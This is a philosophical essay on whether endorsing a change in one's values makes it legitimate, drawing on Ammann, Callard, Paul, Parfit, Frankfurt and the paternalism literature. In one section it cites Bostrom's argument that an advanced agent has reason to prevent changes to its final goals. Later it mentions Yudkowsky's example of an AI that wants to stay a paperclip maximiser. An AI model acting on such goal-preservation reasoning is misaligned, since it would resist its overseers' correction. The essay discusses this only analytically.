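# Whether endorsing a change in one's own values makes the change legitimate

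## What it means to call a value change legitimate

People's values change over their lives. A child who loves animals and means to become a vet may end up caring about music instead, and most new parents come to love someone who did not exist a year or two before. Often the person approves of the change. Some philosophers hold that this approval is enough to make the change legitimate, while others hold that the way it came about must also meet certain conditions, such as the absence of manipulation. The dispute draws on older ones about autonomy, consent and what gives a government the right to rule.

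Nora Ammann's *Premise one* (2023) is part of a series on this question, and the next essay in the series compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel at first finds jazz dull and secretly sleeps through part of a concert he attends with a friend who adores it. But he suspects that he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening attentively and going to more concerts, and after some struggle he comes to love the music as his friend does. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses coercive persuasion, including psychoactive drugs, to make its members love it. Finley has no view of jazz until a video platform's recommendation system repeatedly shows them clips about its joys. A few weeks later Finley is obsessed, goes to concerts and reads books about jazz.

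Any of the three may well say afterwards that they are glad of the change. Ammann nevertheless expects most readers to find Daniel's case unproblematic and Elsa's objectionable, and she places Finley's somewhere between. All three end up with the same harmless taste, so the difference between the cases must lie in how they acquired it.

### What counts as a value change

A value change is a lasting change in what a person cares about for its own sake. In *Can We Change Values?*, a recorded conversation from Minds Almost Meeting, the philosopher Agnes Callard suggests treating valuing as a set of dispositions to hold certain beliefs about a thing, to want to engage with it, and to feel loss, jealousy or anger on its account. On this view, correcting a factual mistake need not change anyone's values. Ammann illustrates this with a yellow box. Someone who likes chocolate wants the box because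 they think there is chocolate in it. When they find it empty, they lose interest in the box but like chocolate as much as before.

Ammann distinguishes three forms of genuine value change. A new value can replace an old one, as when Anna gives up meat because her view of the moral standing of animals has changed. A new value can also be added to existing ones, as when Bob comes to value compassion while still valuing courage. Or an existing value can become more detailed. Clara used to think honesty meant not knowingly saying false things, and now thinks it also rules out deceiving people without saying anything false. Ammann argues that in each case the change shows in how the person reasons and behaves, and that the person's values could have developed differently. Obeying a gunman does not qualify, because the victim acts against values that have not changed.

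Clara's case is a borderline example of value change. Perhaps her idea of honesty always condemned deception of every kind and she had never spelled it out, in which case she has learned what she valued rather than changed it. *Who's in Charge?*, a 2026 study of real conversations with AI chatbots, does not count a value judgment as distorted when the chatbot helps users articulate values they already held. Ammann counts Clara's case as a change because Clara could have refined honesty in another direction, for instance by forming a view about white lies. This test is reasonable but hard to apply, since nobody observes the refinements a person didn't make, and Ammann admits that her talk of what a person "could have" done hides a good deal of nuance.

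Unstable answers are an even bigger problem. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026) asked members of the public which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Each patient's description listed eight features, including the number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add, past violent crimes and drinks per day before diagnosis. The study had five sessions, at most three days apart, with 60 pairs of patients in each. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, in shuffled order to keep participants from remembering them. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed the attention checks, and 404 of those gave valid answers in at least three sessions. The results cover only these 404.

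For each repeated pair, Keswani and colleagues measured how often each person chose the patient they usually chose. A score of 1 means the same answer every time and 0.5 means an even split. On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, least often on pairs where seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. The researchers also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session, then compared the predictions of models from different sessions on 10,000 random pairs. They scored agreement as (observed − chance) / (1 − chance), so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions grew, with a rank correlation of −0.12.

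Participants changed their answers more on pairs that were hard by their own standards and when they weighed many features, so the wavering was not purely random. This doesn't show that their values had changed, because a person who is nearly indifferent between two patients will waver too. The most instructive result concerns 196 participants whose usual answers were fairly steady. Their models tended to become simpler over the sessions, with more weight on fewer features. They may have been tired and saving effort. They may equally have been working out through practice what mattered to them, in which case the later answers express their values better than the earlier ones. Both explanations predict the same choices. Another 153 participants wavered a lot and kept shifting the weight they gave to different features, which fits either a real change of mind or careless answering. Keswani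 and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell these explanations apart from choices alone and need people's reasons as well. Their study covered days and used hypothetical cases and no medical professionals, so it provides little evidence about slow changes over a lifetime.

A control group helps distinguish influence from ordinary wavering, which would appear in every group. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment with one condition aimed at stricter moral judgments, one aimed at more lenient judgments, and a control condition. At three points in time, participants rated how immoral certain acts were and how much punishment they deserved. The shifts persisted for 14 days, and a difference between the groups is evidence of influence. However, two weeks is a short part of a life, and a rating can change because a person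 sees the facts of a case differently while still caring about the same things.

### Legitimacy as a property of the process

A value change is legitimate if the process that produced it was acceptable, whether or not the new value is good. Keswani and colleagues use the word more loosely, calling a change legitimate when it comes from exposure and reflection rather than fatigue or inattention. This usage conflates whether a value changed at all with whether it changed in an acceptable way. Even if Elsa's love of jazz stayed steady from one session to the next, the objection to the cult would remain.

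Ammann judges the process because a value change alters the standard by which the person judges, so it is unclear which standard to use in assessing the result. Before his weeks of listening, Daniel would have rated a life full of concerts rather low, but afterwards he rates it high. Anyone making a large decision faces the same problem. Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves I* begins with the choice whether to take an umbrella on a walk, which depends on how likely rain is and how much the walker minds getting wet. It then turns to the choice whether to have a child, which may itself change what the chooser cares about. Present and later values can favour different choices, and it is not obvious that either should take priority. Asking how the change happened lets one set that conflict aside.

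The argument shows only that people can't use their own values to judge neutrally a change in those values. Other people can still judge the result. If Elsa's cult had taught her to enjoy cruelty, others would be right to say that her new value was bad. The argument does support separating the question of whether a value is good from the question of whether the person came to it legitimately, so that someone can come to a bad value legitimately or to a good one illegitimately.

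Political philosophers already distinguish legitimacy from justice, and Ammann chose the word "legitimacy" with their usage in mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), Philip Pettit calls a state just if the social order it imposes promotes every citizen's freedom from domination, and legitimate if it imposes that order in an appropriate way. A state can be either one without the other. John Rawls agreed that institutions can be legitimate and unjust, but held that just institutions are always legitimate. Applied to values, Rawls's view would make any change with a good enough result legitimate, even one produced by a cult. Ammann's usage follows Pettit's. She thinks the comparison with politics is a deep one but does not develop it.

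Ammann proposes that the legitimacy of a process depends on self-determination, meaning how far the person steers the change, including whether they can still correct its course. Daniel acted on what Callard calls proleptic reasons, which rest on a partial grasp of a good that the person cannot yet fully appreciate, and he could have stopped at any concert. Elsa may have chosen her first meetings with the cult freely, but its methods exploited her psychology and took away her control over the later steps. Finley started without even a partial grasp of the good, and the software that chose the videos served a company's revenue more than Finley's curiosity. It may also have encouraged compulsive watching. Yet nobody drugged or coerced Finley, and Ammann concludes that the case has features of both legitimate and illegitimate change.

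Self-determination comes in degrees, and Ammann says it does not fully explain legitimacy. She wants to test the idea against parenting and education, which are hard cases because a small child steers very little of its own upbringing, yet few people would call every upbringing illegitimate. One of her readers made a similar point about adults, who adopt the values of each new social group they join without much deliberation and without anyone objecting. Judging a change illegitimate also does not settle whether it was acceptable all things considered.

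### Whether final values should ever change

Another reader rejected the whole project, arguing that our truly final values are by definition the ones we do not want changed. On this view, what Ammann calls value change is change in instrumental values, the things we want as means, which can shift as we learn. Wanting our views about society to develop shows only that we hold higher values about how the lower ones should develop, and those higher values should stay fixed.

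*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), a paper on the motives of advanced artificial agents, points out that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, which gives it a reason to prevent changes to them. A change in preferences also looks like a loss under expected utility theory, the standard formal account of rational choice, because the theory evaluates every option by the agent's current preferences.

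But Bostrom lists exceptions. An agent may adopt a new final goal so that others will trust it, or because it already wants to become the kind of agent that is moved by compassion. Humans are often more willing to let their values change. Someone may decide to have a child, predicting that they will value the child for its own sake, even though they don't particularly like children now. Ammann argues that it is too easy to explain such changes by saying the person was pursuing a deeper, constant value all along, such as happiness. If Garry comes to love poetry, one can say that he only ever wanted pleasure and has found a new source of it, but one could have said the same if he had come to love jazz or boxing, so the explanation doesn't predict which he will come to love. She adds that people have limited minds and keep meeting situations they had never imagined, so they cannot already have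 a complete stance on something wholly new.

The reader who raised the objection granted that actual people are not coherent enough to have unchangeable final values. This weakens the objection, because the question of legitimacy is about actual people. A higher value about how one's other values should change is also already a view about which changes are legitimate. Bostrom is still right that a person's present values give them reason to resist some changes. Earlier values therefore count in judging whether a change is legitimate, but they don't settle the question unless one assumes at the outset that the earlier self's standards are the right ones.

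### Three claims about endorsement

Endorsement is a person's approval of a change in their own values, whether before, during or after the change. It could bear on legitimacy in several ways, and much confusion comes from not distinguishing them.

One claim is that endorsement is sufficient for legitimacy, so any change the person approves of is legitimate. Elsa's change would then be as legitimate as Daniel's, provided she approves of it. A different claim is that endorsement is necessary, so no change is legitimate without it. Under this claim alone, Elsa's approval would not be enough to make her change legitimate, since the change might fail some other requirement. The claim also rules out some changes that look innocent, such as that of a man who lost his faith through honest argument and wishes he hadn't. Someone who accepts both claims holds that a change is legitimate if and only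 if the person endorses it. Someone who denies both holds that a change can be legitimate even if the person regrets it and illegitimate even if the person is delighted with it, and that approval is at most evidence about how the change came about.

All of these have counterparts in the theory of the state, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys. For the sociologist Max Weber, a regime is legitimate if its subjects believe in it. He meant this as a description, but as a standard for judging regimes it would make endorsement sufficient. David Beetham objected that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, which requires more than their believing it legitimate. John Locke thought the consent of the governed was necessary but not sufficient, because a ruler who suspends natural law is illegitimate whatever the people have agreed to. Some interpreters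 think that for Locke consent is not even necessary, and its absence is only a sign that something is wrong.

The criteria in *Who's in Charge?* come closest to Locke's position as it is usually read. A user whose position has changed counts as having learned something morally if they reflected on the chatbot's perspective, integrated it thoughtfully and feel that the new view authentically represents their values. Elsa might well report that feeling, but a person applying these criteria would still have to find out whether she had reflected at all.

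## Endorsement before, during and after the change

Saying that a person endorses a change doesn't specify which version of the person endorses it, or when. Elsa approves of her love of jazz after a year in the cult, but the prospect would probably have horrified her a week before she joined. A person's judgements before, during and after a change often differ from one another and from idealised endorsement, which is the approval the person would give if they were better informed and reasoning well.

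### Endorsement beforehand

Prior endorsement is attractive because it comes from someone the influence has not yet affected. Patients consent to an operation before the anaesthetic, and for similar reasons Elsa's opinion of the cult seems most trustworthy before it gives her any drugs. But she can know little at that point.

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that this ignorance affects many of life's biggest decisions. In *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, Paul (2019) imagines that Dracula offers someone a single chance to become a vampire. Every vampire the person consults recommends it, and a friend who has already accepted explains that only vampires can understand the value of being one. Their testimony is suspect, because Dracula's bite may have changed what they want. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches people something no description could have and changes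 what they care about most deeply. Going to college, joining the military, emigrating and having a child can all be transformative.

Many people decide whether to have a child by asking what their life as a parent would be like. They can't know this until they are parents, so they can't say how good the outcome would be, whereas someone deciding whether to take an umbrella already knows what getting wet is like. Paul argues that statistics don't solve the problem, since a forecast of how much joy and stress to expect leaves out the character of the experience. Prospective parents also don't know what they will care about once they have a child. This argument applies only when the decision depends on what the new life will be like. Someone who enlists out of duty can approve in advance for reasons they already understand.

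According to a review of *Transformative Experience* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Paul's preferred solution is to redescribe the choice so that people ask whether they value discovering what the new life is like, good or bad. They can answer that in advance. This may make the choice rational, but it is a poor basis for legitimacy, because a person who values discovery for its own sake has approved of whatever they end up caring about, and could join Elsa's cult for that reason.

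Callard replies by appealing to proleptic reasons like Daniel's, which need only a partial grasp of a good. In an interview with Richard Marshall, she explains that such a reason has two sides. A student may listen to classical music to get a good grade or to seem cultured. If the student is an aspirant, meaning someone working to acquire a new value, they are also embarrassed to need such motives and are trying to become someone who listens for the music's own sake. Thomason's review of *Aspiration* quotes her as saying that people can act rationally on a conception of the good that is "not quite on target", as long as they know it isn't. Callard's *Proleptic Reasons* (2016) adds that such reasons do not follow from the person's current desires, because learning to value something new is not a way of satisfying the values one already has.

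In *Eros, Interest, and Partiality* (2024), Ben Wolfson accepts that Callard has noticed something real but finds her theory baffling, because her aspirants seem to respect their pursuits without wanting to engage in them. A partial grasp of music may just be liking it a little and being curious about the rest. On either account, Daniel had a sensible reason to start listening.

Callard's reply makes it rational to begin, but it gives the earlier self little to endorse. In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, a chapter of *Aspiration*, Callard (2018) says that aspirants can't be sure they even want the new value until they have finished acquiring it. She also denies that people can create values in themselves by endorsing them. People have to assess a possible new value using the values they already hold, and they can conclude at most that the new one would fit. A woman may decide that her feminism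 ought to make her care about some form of political activism, and still not care about it. Requiring full endorsement in advance would therefore allow only changes that a person's existing values recommend, such as taking up exercise for health. It would exclude Daniel, who at the outset could approve only of trying.

### Gandhi and the murder pills

Prior endorsement faces a separate problem when a change happens in small steps. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he foresees the killings and judges them by his current values. Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012) divides the pill into small doses. Gandhi would refuse the whole pill even for a million dollars, but he accepts a million dollars to take a pill that makes him only 1% less reluctant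 to murder. He reasons that he could give the money to charity and would behave almost exactly as before, but he then gets the same offer again.

Alexander supposes that the original Gandhi is willing to go down to 95% of his original reluctance and no further, and that each later Gandhi is likewise comfortable with a version of himself five points more murderous. If each pill removes one percentage point of the original reluctance, the sequence goes like this:

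| Pills taken | Money received | Reluctance left | Lowest level this Gandhi accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 100% | 95% |
| 5 | $5 million | 95% | 90% |
| 10 | $10 million | 90% | 85% |
| 50 | $50 million | 50% | 45% |
| 95 | $95 million | 5% | 0% |
| 100 | $100 million | 0% | – |

After *n* pills Gandhi has (100 − *n*)% of his reluctance left and is willing to go down to (95 − *n*)%. His stopping point is always five pills away, so he keeps going until he has no reluctance left. If each pill instead removed 1% of whatever remained, he would lose half his reluctance after about 69 pills rather than 50, but he would still never want to stop.

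Gandhi approves of each pill just before he takes it, yet the original Gandhi rejects 95 of the 100. Anyone who thinks prior endorsement is sufficient must therefore say whose endorsement counts. If it is that of the self just before each step, Gandhi becomes a murderer legitimately. If it is that of the original self, every change after the fifth pill is illegitimate. That seems right for Gandhi, but by the same rule it would be illegitimate for a bigot to soften a little every year through friendships with his neighbours, approving of each step, if his younger self would have hated the result. Gandhi's case is persuasive partly because murder is bad, which is an objection to the new value rather than to the process. Most lives also lack an obvious original self, whereas Gandhi has one because the pills begin on a particular day.

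A Gandhi who foresaw the whole sequence might refuse even the first pill, but Alexander finds it odd to turn down what is practically a free million dollars. He suggests that Gandhi bind himself in advance, either by swearing to stop at five pills or by giving his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. The Gandhi at 95% would love to make the same arrangement for a limit of 90%, and the original Gandhi gets his way only because he acts first.

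### Endorsement afterwards

The later self knows things that the earlier self couldn't. If Paul is right, only a parent can say what being a parent is worth to them, and the parent also has to live with the decision. Callard goes further. She argues that aspirants look up to the person they are trying to become, and that their efforts succeed or fail by that person's standards. In her view, the earlier self has no authority over the new values just because it came first, since a still earlier self would then have a better claim, and so on without end.

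Endorsement after a change is hard to rely on because the person judges the change by values it produced. Paul observes that some parents are surprised by what parenthood is like, but that becoming a parent changes them so that they welcome it. This may be a happy outcome, but it doesn't show whether they had reason to want it beforehand. Bostrom's point that agents have reason to protect their present goals applies to bad goals as well as good ones. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI system that wants to go on caring only about paperclips, and by the same reasoning a fully murderous Gandhi would refuse a pill that restored his pacifism. Agents with opposite values can each endorse their own, so their endorsement gives us no way to choose between those values.

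Callard has an answer to this, but it requires knowing whether a value is good before one can tell whether a person aspired to it. She told Marshall that nobody can become bad by aspiring, because aspiration is a way of learning about value and people can't learn what isn't true. A recruit who works his way into a cruel sect, sensing something fine in its brotherhood, may be in the same state of mind as Daniel. Callard's account would distinguish them by the worth of what they came to value, but legitimacy is supposed to be a separate matter from that.

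Derek Parfit's (1973) story of a young Russian nobleman offers a reason to side with the earlier self. The young man expects to inherit vast estates in several years and, being a socialist, intends to give the land to the peasants. He knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and he makes her promise never to agree, even if he asks. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as having ceased to exist. His ideals do fade, and he asks her to revoke the document.

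A smoker who has made a friend promise to withhold cigarettes can't cancel the promise by begging, because addiction clouds the smoker's judgment. Parfit stipulates that nothing clouds the older Russian's judgment. Most people think that someone of sound mind can always release others from promises made to them. If so, the wife can consider herself still bound only if the man now asking is not, in the relevant sense, the man she promised. Parfit finds this reasoning intelligible. He thinks a person's identity over time consists of bodily and psychological continuity. Because the psychological connections can weaken over the years, one can divide a life into successive selves, much as historians divide England's past into Anglo-Saxon and medieval periods.

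Beck (1989) objects in *Parfit and the Russians* that this division also undermines the young man's authority. If the older man is a different self who can't release the wife, the younger man has no right to give away the older man's inheritance, since on Parfit's view people can bind only themselves by their promises. If the two are not so different, because the older man keeps many of the younger man's memories, traits and projects, he also keeps some right to release her. Beck quotes a 1984 version of the story in which the young man asks his wife to regard the older one as his "corrupted later self". The word "corrupted", which was not in the 1973 version, assumes the point in dispute, since the older man may well believe that he has grown up.

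Beck's objection seems right. Calling the two men separate selves takes authority from both equally. The story also concerns a promise about land, and even if the wife should refuse, she only prevents the gift from being undone. The older man remains free to change his values, and nothing in the story shows that he changed them illegitimately.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that a person's past, present and future selves share authority. In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), he treats a person as a collective of these selves, with the present self deciding for all of them until the next one takes over. Future selves deserve some weight because the decision affects them. Past selves may deserve some too, if they made sacrifices that put the present self where it is. Perhaps the present self can give its own values slightly more weight.

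In an invented example, someone rates staying childless at 6 and adopting at 4, but expects to rate adopting at 9 as a parent. If they stay childless, their values stay the same and that option scores 6. Leaving past selves aside, adopting scores 4(1 − *w*) + 9*w*, where *w* is the parent's share of the weight. Adopting scores higher when *w* is more than 0.4. Pettigrew deliberately leaves the exact weights open, so two people in this position could reasonably choose differently. The calculation assumes that a 9 from the parent means the same as a 9 from the childless person, which is hard to establish.

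Pettigrew was asking how to choose rationally, and his answer doesn't easily apply to legitimacy. Joining a cult would affect Elsa's future self as much as adopting a child affects a future parent, so her future love of jazz would also have to be given weight. A cult could then strengthen the case for joining by making its members love jazz more intensely. To avoid this result, Pettigrew would have to discount values that arose in the wrong way, which would require an independent account of which ways are wrong.

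### Endorsement during the change

A person in the middle of a change has some access to both the old outlook and the new one, and can often still act on their judgment of the change. Partway through his weeks of listening, Daniel could remember being bored, was starting to hear what his friend heard, and could have stayed at home the next evening.

Approval at this stage is hard to interpret, however. Callard describes aspirants as in conflict between the outlook they are leaving and the one they are trying to enter, without fully identifying with the new one. She also tells Marshall that they do work they don't always enjoy while pretending, even to themselves, that they enjoy it. If Daniel had said in the second week that he loved the concerts, this might have been part of his effort to love them. Disapproval is no easier to interpret, since almost anyone learning something difficult sometimes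 wishes they had never started.

Gandhi, meanwhile, approves at every stage. His case suggests that a person's judgment during the change is worth most early on, before their standards have moved far, and that we should compare it with what they said at the start. Callard mentions another sign, which is that aspirants depend on their teachers less and less, like a child learning to ride a bicycle. A cult, by contrast, has reason to keep its members dependent.

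### Idealised endorsement

The best reason to consult an imagined self is that all the actual selves may be wrong about something important. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, gives the example of Betty, who feels passionately about a cause without knowing that her passion comes from a wish to impress her friend Beatrice. She endorses her new value, but an imagined Betty who knew where it came from would reject it.

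Carlsmith objects to the theory that things are valuable for a person because an idealised version of that person would value them. His objections also apply to idealised endorsement as a test of legitimacy, because both require a choice of which idealised version to consult. Full information isn't a neutral requirement, because a being that had it would be nothing like a human. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Its ideal world contains complex patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines, and it can't explain to him what is good about them. It tells him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. He can't tell whether it has seen something precious or gone wrong. More facts won't settle this if, as he assumes, facts alone don't determine what to want for its own sake. He also suspects that the same person could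 reach very different values by learning the same facts in a different order.

Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or direct logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to them. An idealised version of the altruist who has read the novel would endorse becoming an egoist, while one who hasn't might reject the idea. To choose which version to consult, we must first decide whether reading the novel is a way of learning or a kind of brainwashing. That decision is itself a judgment about which processes are legitimate, so idealised endorsement can't replace such judgments.

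Letting people choose how to idealise their own values is a problem because many have no settled view, and some would choose a method that kept them permanently ignorant. Letting the idealised self choose is circular, because the method determines what that self would be like. Carlsmith points out that anyone able to brainwash him into caring only about paperclips could probably also make him regard the brainwashing as enlightenment.

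Carlsmith still sees some use for idealisation, because different methods might lead to similar values, and even partial agreement would help. None of his remotely plausible idealised selves wants to devote its resources to eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake for him. Agreement of this kind might also count against some changes in values, perhaps including Gandhi's. Where the idealised selves disagree, Carlsmith would treat them as advisers whom the actual person can follow or ignore. Nobody can question these advisers, though, and the leaders of Elsa's cult could always insist that she would thank them if she understood.

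Ammann has similar doubts. One of her readers suggested that an illegitimate change could still be acceptable if both the present self and a better-informed future self would endorse it. The reader compared this to crossing a hanging bridge on which stopping halfway risks injury. Ammann sees the appeal of the example, because people are sometimes better off committing to a course for a while. But she doesn't know whether a person has one coherent ideal self or several, or how anyone could find out what such a self would accept. She prefers to rely on the legitimacy of the process and admits that this sometimes means giving up a good change. If a button could make everyone in the world peaceful, her criterion would forbid pressing it unless each person could back out.

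## The case that endorsement is enough

If everyone in the world would be glad of the peace that Ammann's button brought, it can seem fussy to object to how they came by it. Someone who takes that view holds that endorsement is sufficient for legitimacy. One can assemble an argument for this from work on free will, well-being and paternalism:

1. A person is the final authority on their own values.
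2. Nobody's values are free of outside causes.
3. Having outside causes therefore can't stop a value from being a person's own, and what makes it their own is how they regard it now.
4. If a person has made a new value their own and has no complaint about how they got it, nobody else can complain on their behalf.

A change that someone fully approves of would then need no further justification, whatever caused it. Most philosophers who defend these claims were writing about moral responsibility or welfare, not legitimacy, and some would reject the conclusion.

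### Authority over one's own values

The claim about authority also appears in theories of well-being. Hawkins (2008) explains in *Well-Being, Autonomy, and the Horizon Problem* that many people find it hard to believe that something could be good for a person if it were unconnected to that person's psychology. Popular theories therefore treat the person's own outlook as the authority on what is good for them. The philosopher L. W. Sumner, who holds such a view, takes happiness to be a lasting positive attitude to one's life, which involves both judging that one's life meets one's own standards and feeling that it is rewarding.

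People with this sort of authority can still be mistaken. Carlsmith's Betty was wrong about where her passion for her cause came from, and Sumner counts people's satisfaction with their lives as well informed only if further information wouldn't change it. But correcting people's factual mistakes is different from correcting what they care about. If Betty learned about her wish to impress Beatrice and still cared about the cause, a friend who told her to stop caring could appeal to little except the friend's own values.

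### Making a desire one's own

The best-known account of what makes a desire a person's own comes from Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Many animals want things, but Frankfurt thinks only humans also have desires about their desires, such as wanting to want to exercise. He calls these second-order desires. A person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. For example, a doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug, in order to understand the patients, without wanting to take it. Frankfurt is more interested in cases where a person wants a particular desire to move them to act.

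Frankfurt compares two addicts who always give in to their cravings. The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to abstain, and he wants the desire to abstain to win. By taking sides he identifies with that desire, which makes it more truly his own, and he can sensibly say that the craving is a force other than himself. The second addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may have the same conflicting desires but doesn't care which wins. *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame* (Talbert 2009) describes another of Frankfurt's examples, the willing addict, who is happy to be an addict but would take the drug whatever he thought about it. He isn't free to have a different will, but he has made this one his own by approving of it.

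One objection to Frankfurt's view is that a second-order desire can represent what the person wants only if a third-order desire supports it, and so on without end. Frankfurt replies that someone who wants without reservation to be moved by the desire to concentrate on their work has already settled all further questions of this kind. He places no restriction on people's grounds for siding with one desire over another, and accepts that they may do so capriciously and irresponsibly. On this account, how a desire arose can't disqualify it.

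Frankfurt accepted that this holds even for people whose desires someone else has implanted. In a later reply, quoted in Cyr's *Carving a Life from Legacy* (2018), he writes that a manipulator may give a person "a new character", and that the person is then morally responsible for acting on it. He adds that it doesn't matter whether the causes were natural forces or another human being's designs.

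The philosopher Alfred Mele's story of Beth, which Cyr retells, shows how much Frankfurt accepts. Beth is a sweet-natured woman who worked for years to overcome her selfishness. While she sleeps, psychologists erase her values and implant those of Chuck, who enjoys torturing animals and has trained himself to have no qualms about it. Beth wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George. The desire surprises her, but she finds it fits everything she now values, and she kills him wholeheartedly. She meets Frankfurt's conditions for acting freely, but many people who hear the story think she isn't free.

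Cyr defends Frankfurt by arguing that Beth's position is less unusual than it looks. If people ever act freely, there must be a first time, and then they act from a character they had no hand in forming. Requiring that they chose this character earlier doesn't help, because they would have needed a still earlier character to choose it with. Cyr uses Greg Egan's short story "Reasons to Be Cheerful" as an illustration. Its narrator, Mark, has lost the capacity for pleasure through brain damage, and a doctor restores it with an artificial network that combines the brain records of 4,000 dead men. Mark can then adjust his own tastes, and he makes himself fall in love with a customer at the bookshop where he works. He worries that the choice wasn't really his, but decides that his parents and ten million ancestors were already in his head, and that 4,000 more make little difference. Cyr points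 out that ordinary people, unlike Mark, seldom know where their tastes came from.

All this shows that a value isn't disqualified merely because its cause came from outside, but some outside causes may still disqualify it. Beliefs have outside causes too, and a belief that someone got from a reliable map is better justified than one they got from a hypnotist. Cyr also grants that manipulation leaves Beth less free than an ordinary adult, because she has less control over what she is like. If legitimacy depends on how far people steer their own changes, as Ammann thinks, that loss of control counts against the change whether or not Beth endorses it.

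Responsibility is also distinct from legitimacy. Talbert agrees with Frankfurt that Beth would deserve blame for maliciously injuring someone. He argues that blame responds to the ill will people show us, and that Beth's ill will is real wherever it came from. This gives George's family a reason to blame Beth, but it doesn't excuse the psychologists. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (2024) discusses a milder example of Mele's. Carl has sworn off snacks for six months but still feels a few urges a day to eat one. He can always resist them, though he occasionally gives in. Someone then gives him roughly one extra urge a day by flashing subliminal messages at him, and he gives in to about 5% of these. Mele finds it implausible that Carl's responsibility for those snacks depends on where the urges came from. That seems right, but whoever flashed the messages has still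 wronged Carl. Even if Frankfurt is right about which values are a person's own, someone who thinks endorsement is enough has to explain why owning a value removes any complaint about how one acquired it.

### Consent after the fact

Work on paternalism offers an explanation. Consent beforehand can make an otherwise wrongful act permissible, as when a patient agrees to surgery, and some philosophers think consent afterwards can do the same. In 1972 Gerald Dworkin suggested that parents who restrict a child are betting that the child will later recognise the wisdom of the restriction. Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, developed this suggestion into a theory. Carter calls an act paternalistic if it interferes coercively with someone mainly for that person's welfare, and holds that its justification depends on the person's actual consent. Van De Veer (1979) lists the conditions in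 *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*. It is enough that the person explicitly consents before or after the interference, or is afterwards disposed to consent when asked or told a relevant fact.

Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, makes the idea more precise by separating consent from gratitude. Suppose a prankster throws someone's bag into a river, and neither of them knows that a poisonous scorpion has just crawled into it. The owner can be glad of the prank and still demand compensation for the ruined belongings. To consent afterwards, in Chwang's sense, is to give up any claim against the other person and not mind what they did, whether or not one is glad of the result.

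People who say they are glad their values changed may be glad only of the result. Elsa could love jazz and still be outraged that the cult drugged her. Her approval of the music would then not count in favour of the cult's methods, so anyone who thinks endorsement is enough should require her to approve of both the result and the methods.

Chwang answers most objections to later consent by showing that they apply to prior consent as well. People idealize their schooldays in memory, but they also idealize things they look forward to, and they change their minds before an event as well as after it. These replies show that the timing of consent isn't what matters, but they don't show that later consent is always enough, and neither Carter nor Chwang thinks it is. In the 1974 thesis *A justification of paternalism*, Carter excludes consent gained by "warping" the person's preferences and consent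 that rests on missing information or a logical error. Chwang excludes consent caused by brainwashing because it bypasses the person's rational processes, but leaves open how to distinguish such causes from acceptable ones. Both therefore accept a historical condition, a requirement on how a person came to hold an attitude.

Chwang's hardest case is a man who has sex with women who refuse him, reasonably expecting that they will consent afterwards. This is still rape. Chwang replies, among other things, that sex needs special rules, since a woman's refusal today outweighs her consent yesterday. But if later consent counts for less in something as intimate as sex, it may also count for less when someone alters a person's deepest values.

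Other philosophers put less weight on a value's origin and more on the quality of the later endorsement. Wilkinson (2003) describes two of them in *Against Dworkin's Endorsement Constraint*, a critique of Ronald Dworkin's view that people must endorse their lives to benefit from them. Sumner holds that someone can genuinely endorse a way of life even after indoctrination. George Sher responds to the objection that a state violates people's autonomy if it steers them towards good lives. He argues that their later endorsement can meet this objection if it responds to reasons, which means roughly that they hold the value because of the reasons for it and would reconsider if they met good reasons against it.

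These proposals explain how a person can make a value their own after someone else has instilled it. A boy whose parents force him to practise the piano may play at first out of fear, and twenty years later because of what he hears in the music. It would be strange to deny that his love of the piano is now his own. But on both views approval is enough only if it is of the right kind, and somebody has to judge whether it is. Sumner does not accept every contented person's word either. Hawkins explains that Sumner also requires people's satisfaction to be autonomous, and tests this by looking at the social origins of their values.

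### "As judged by themselves"

A similar standard is common in the literature on nudges, which steer people by changing how options are presented, without forbidding anything. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed in 2008 that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Cardiff University's *Nudging for Changing Selves* explains that, on this view, a nudge towards healthy food helps people who already want to eat healthily choose food that serves that goal, rather than trying to make anyone want to eat healthily.

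Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, finds the standard clear enough when a nudge helps people get what they know they want or helps them with a self-control problem. It is less clear when people would be content with the results of several different nudges, or when the nudge itself produced the preference by which they judge it. Collins (2018), in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes Sunstein's example of Mary, who gets a cheap Bronze health plan by default and doesn't want to switch. If the default were the more expensive Gold plan, Mary would be content with that instead. Such cases may be common. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, objects that Thaler and Sunstein measure choices against people's own "purified" preferences, although behavioural economists have found that people have no stable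 ranking of their options.

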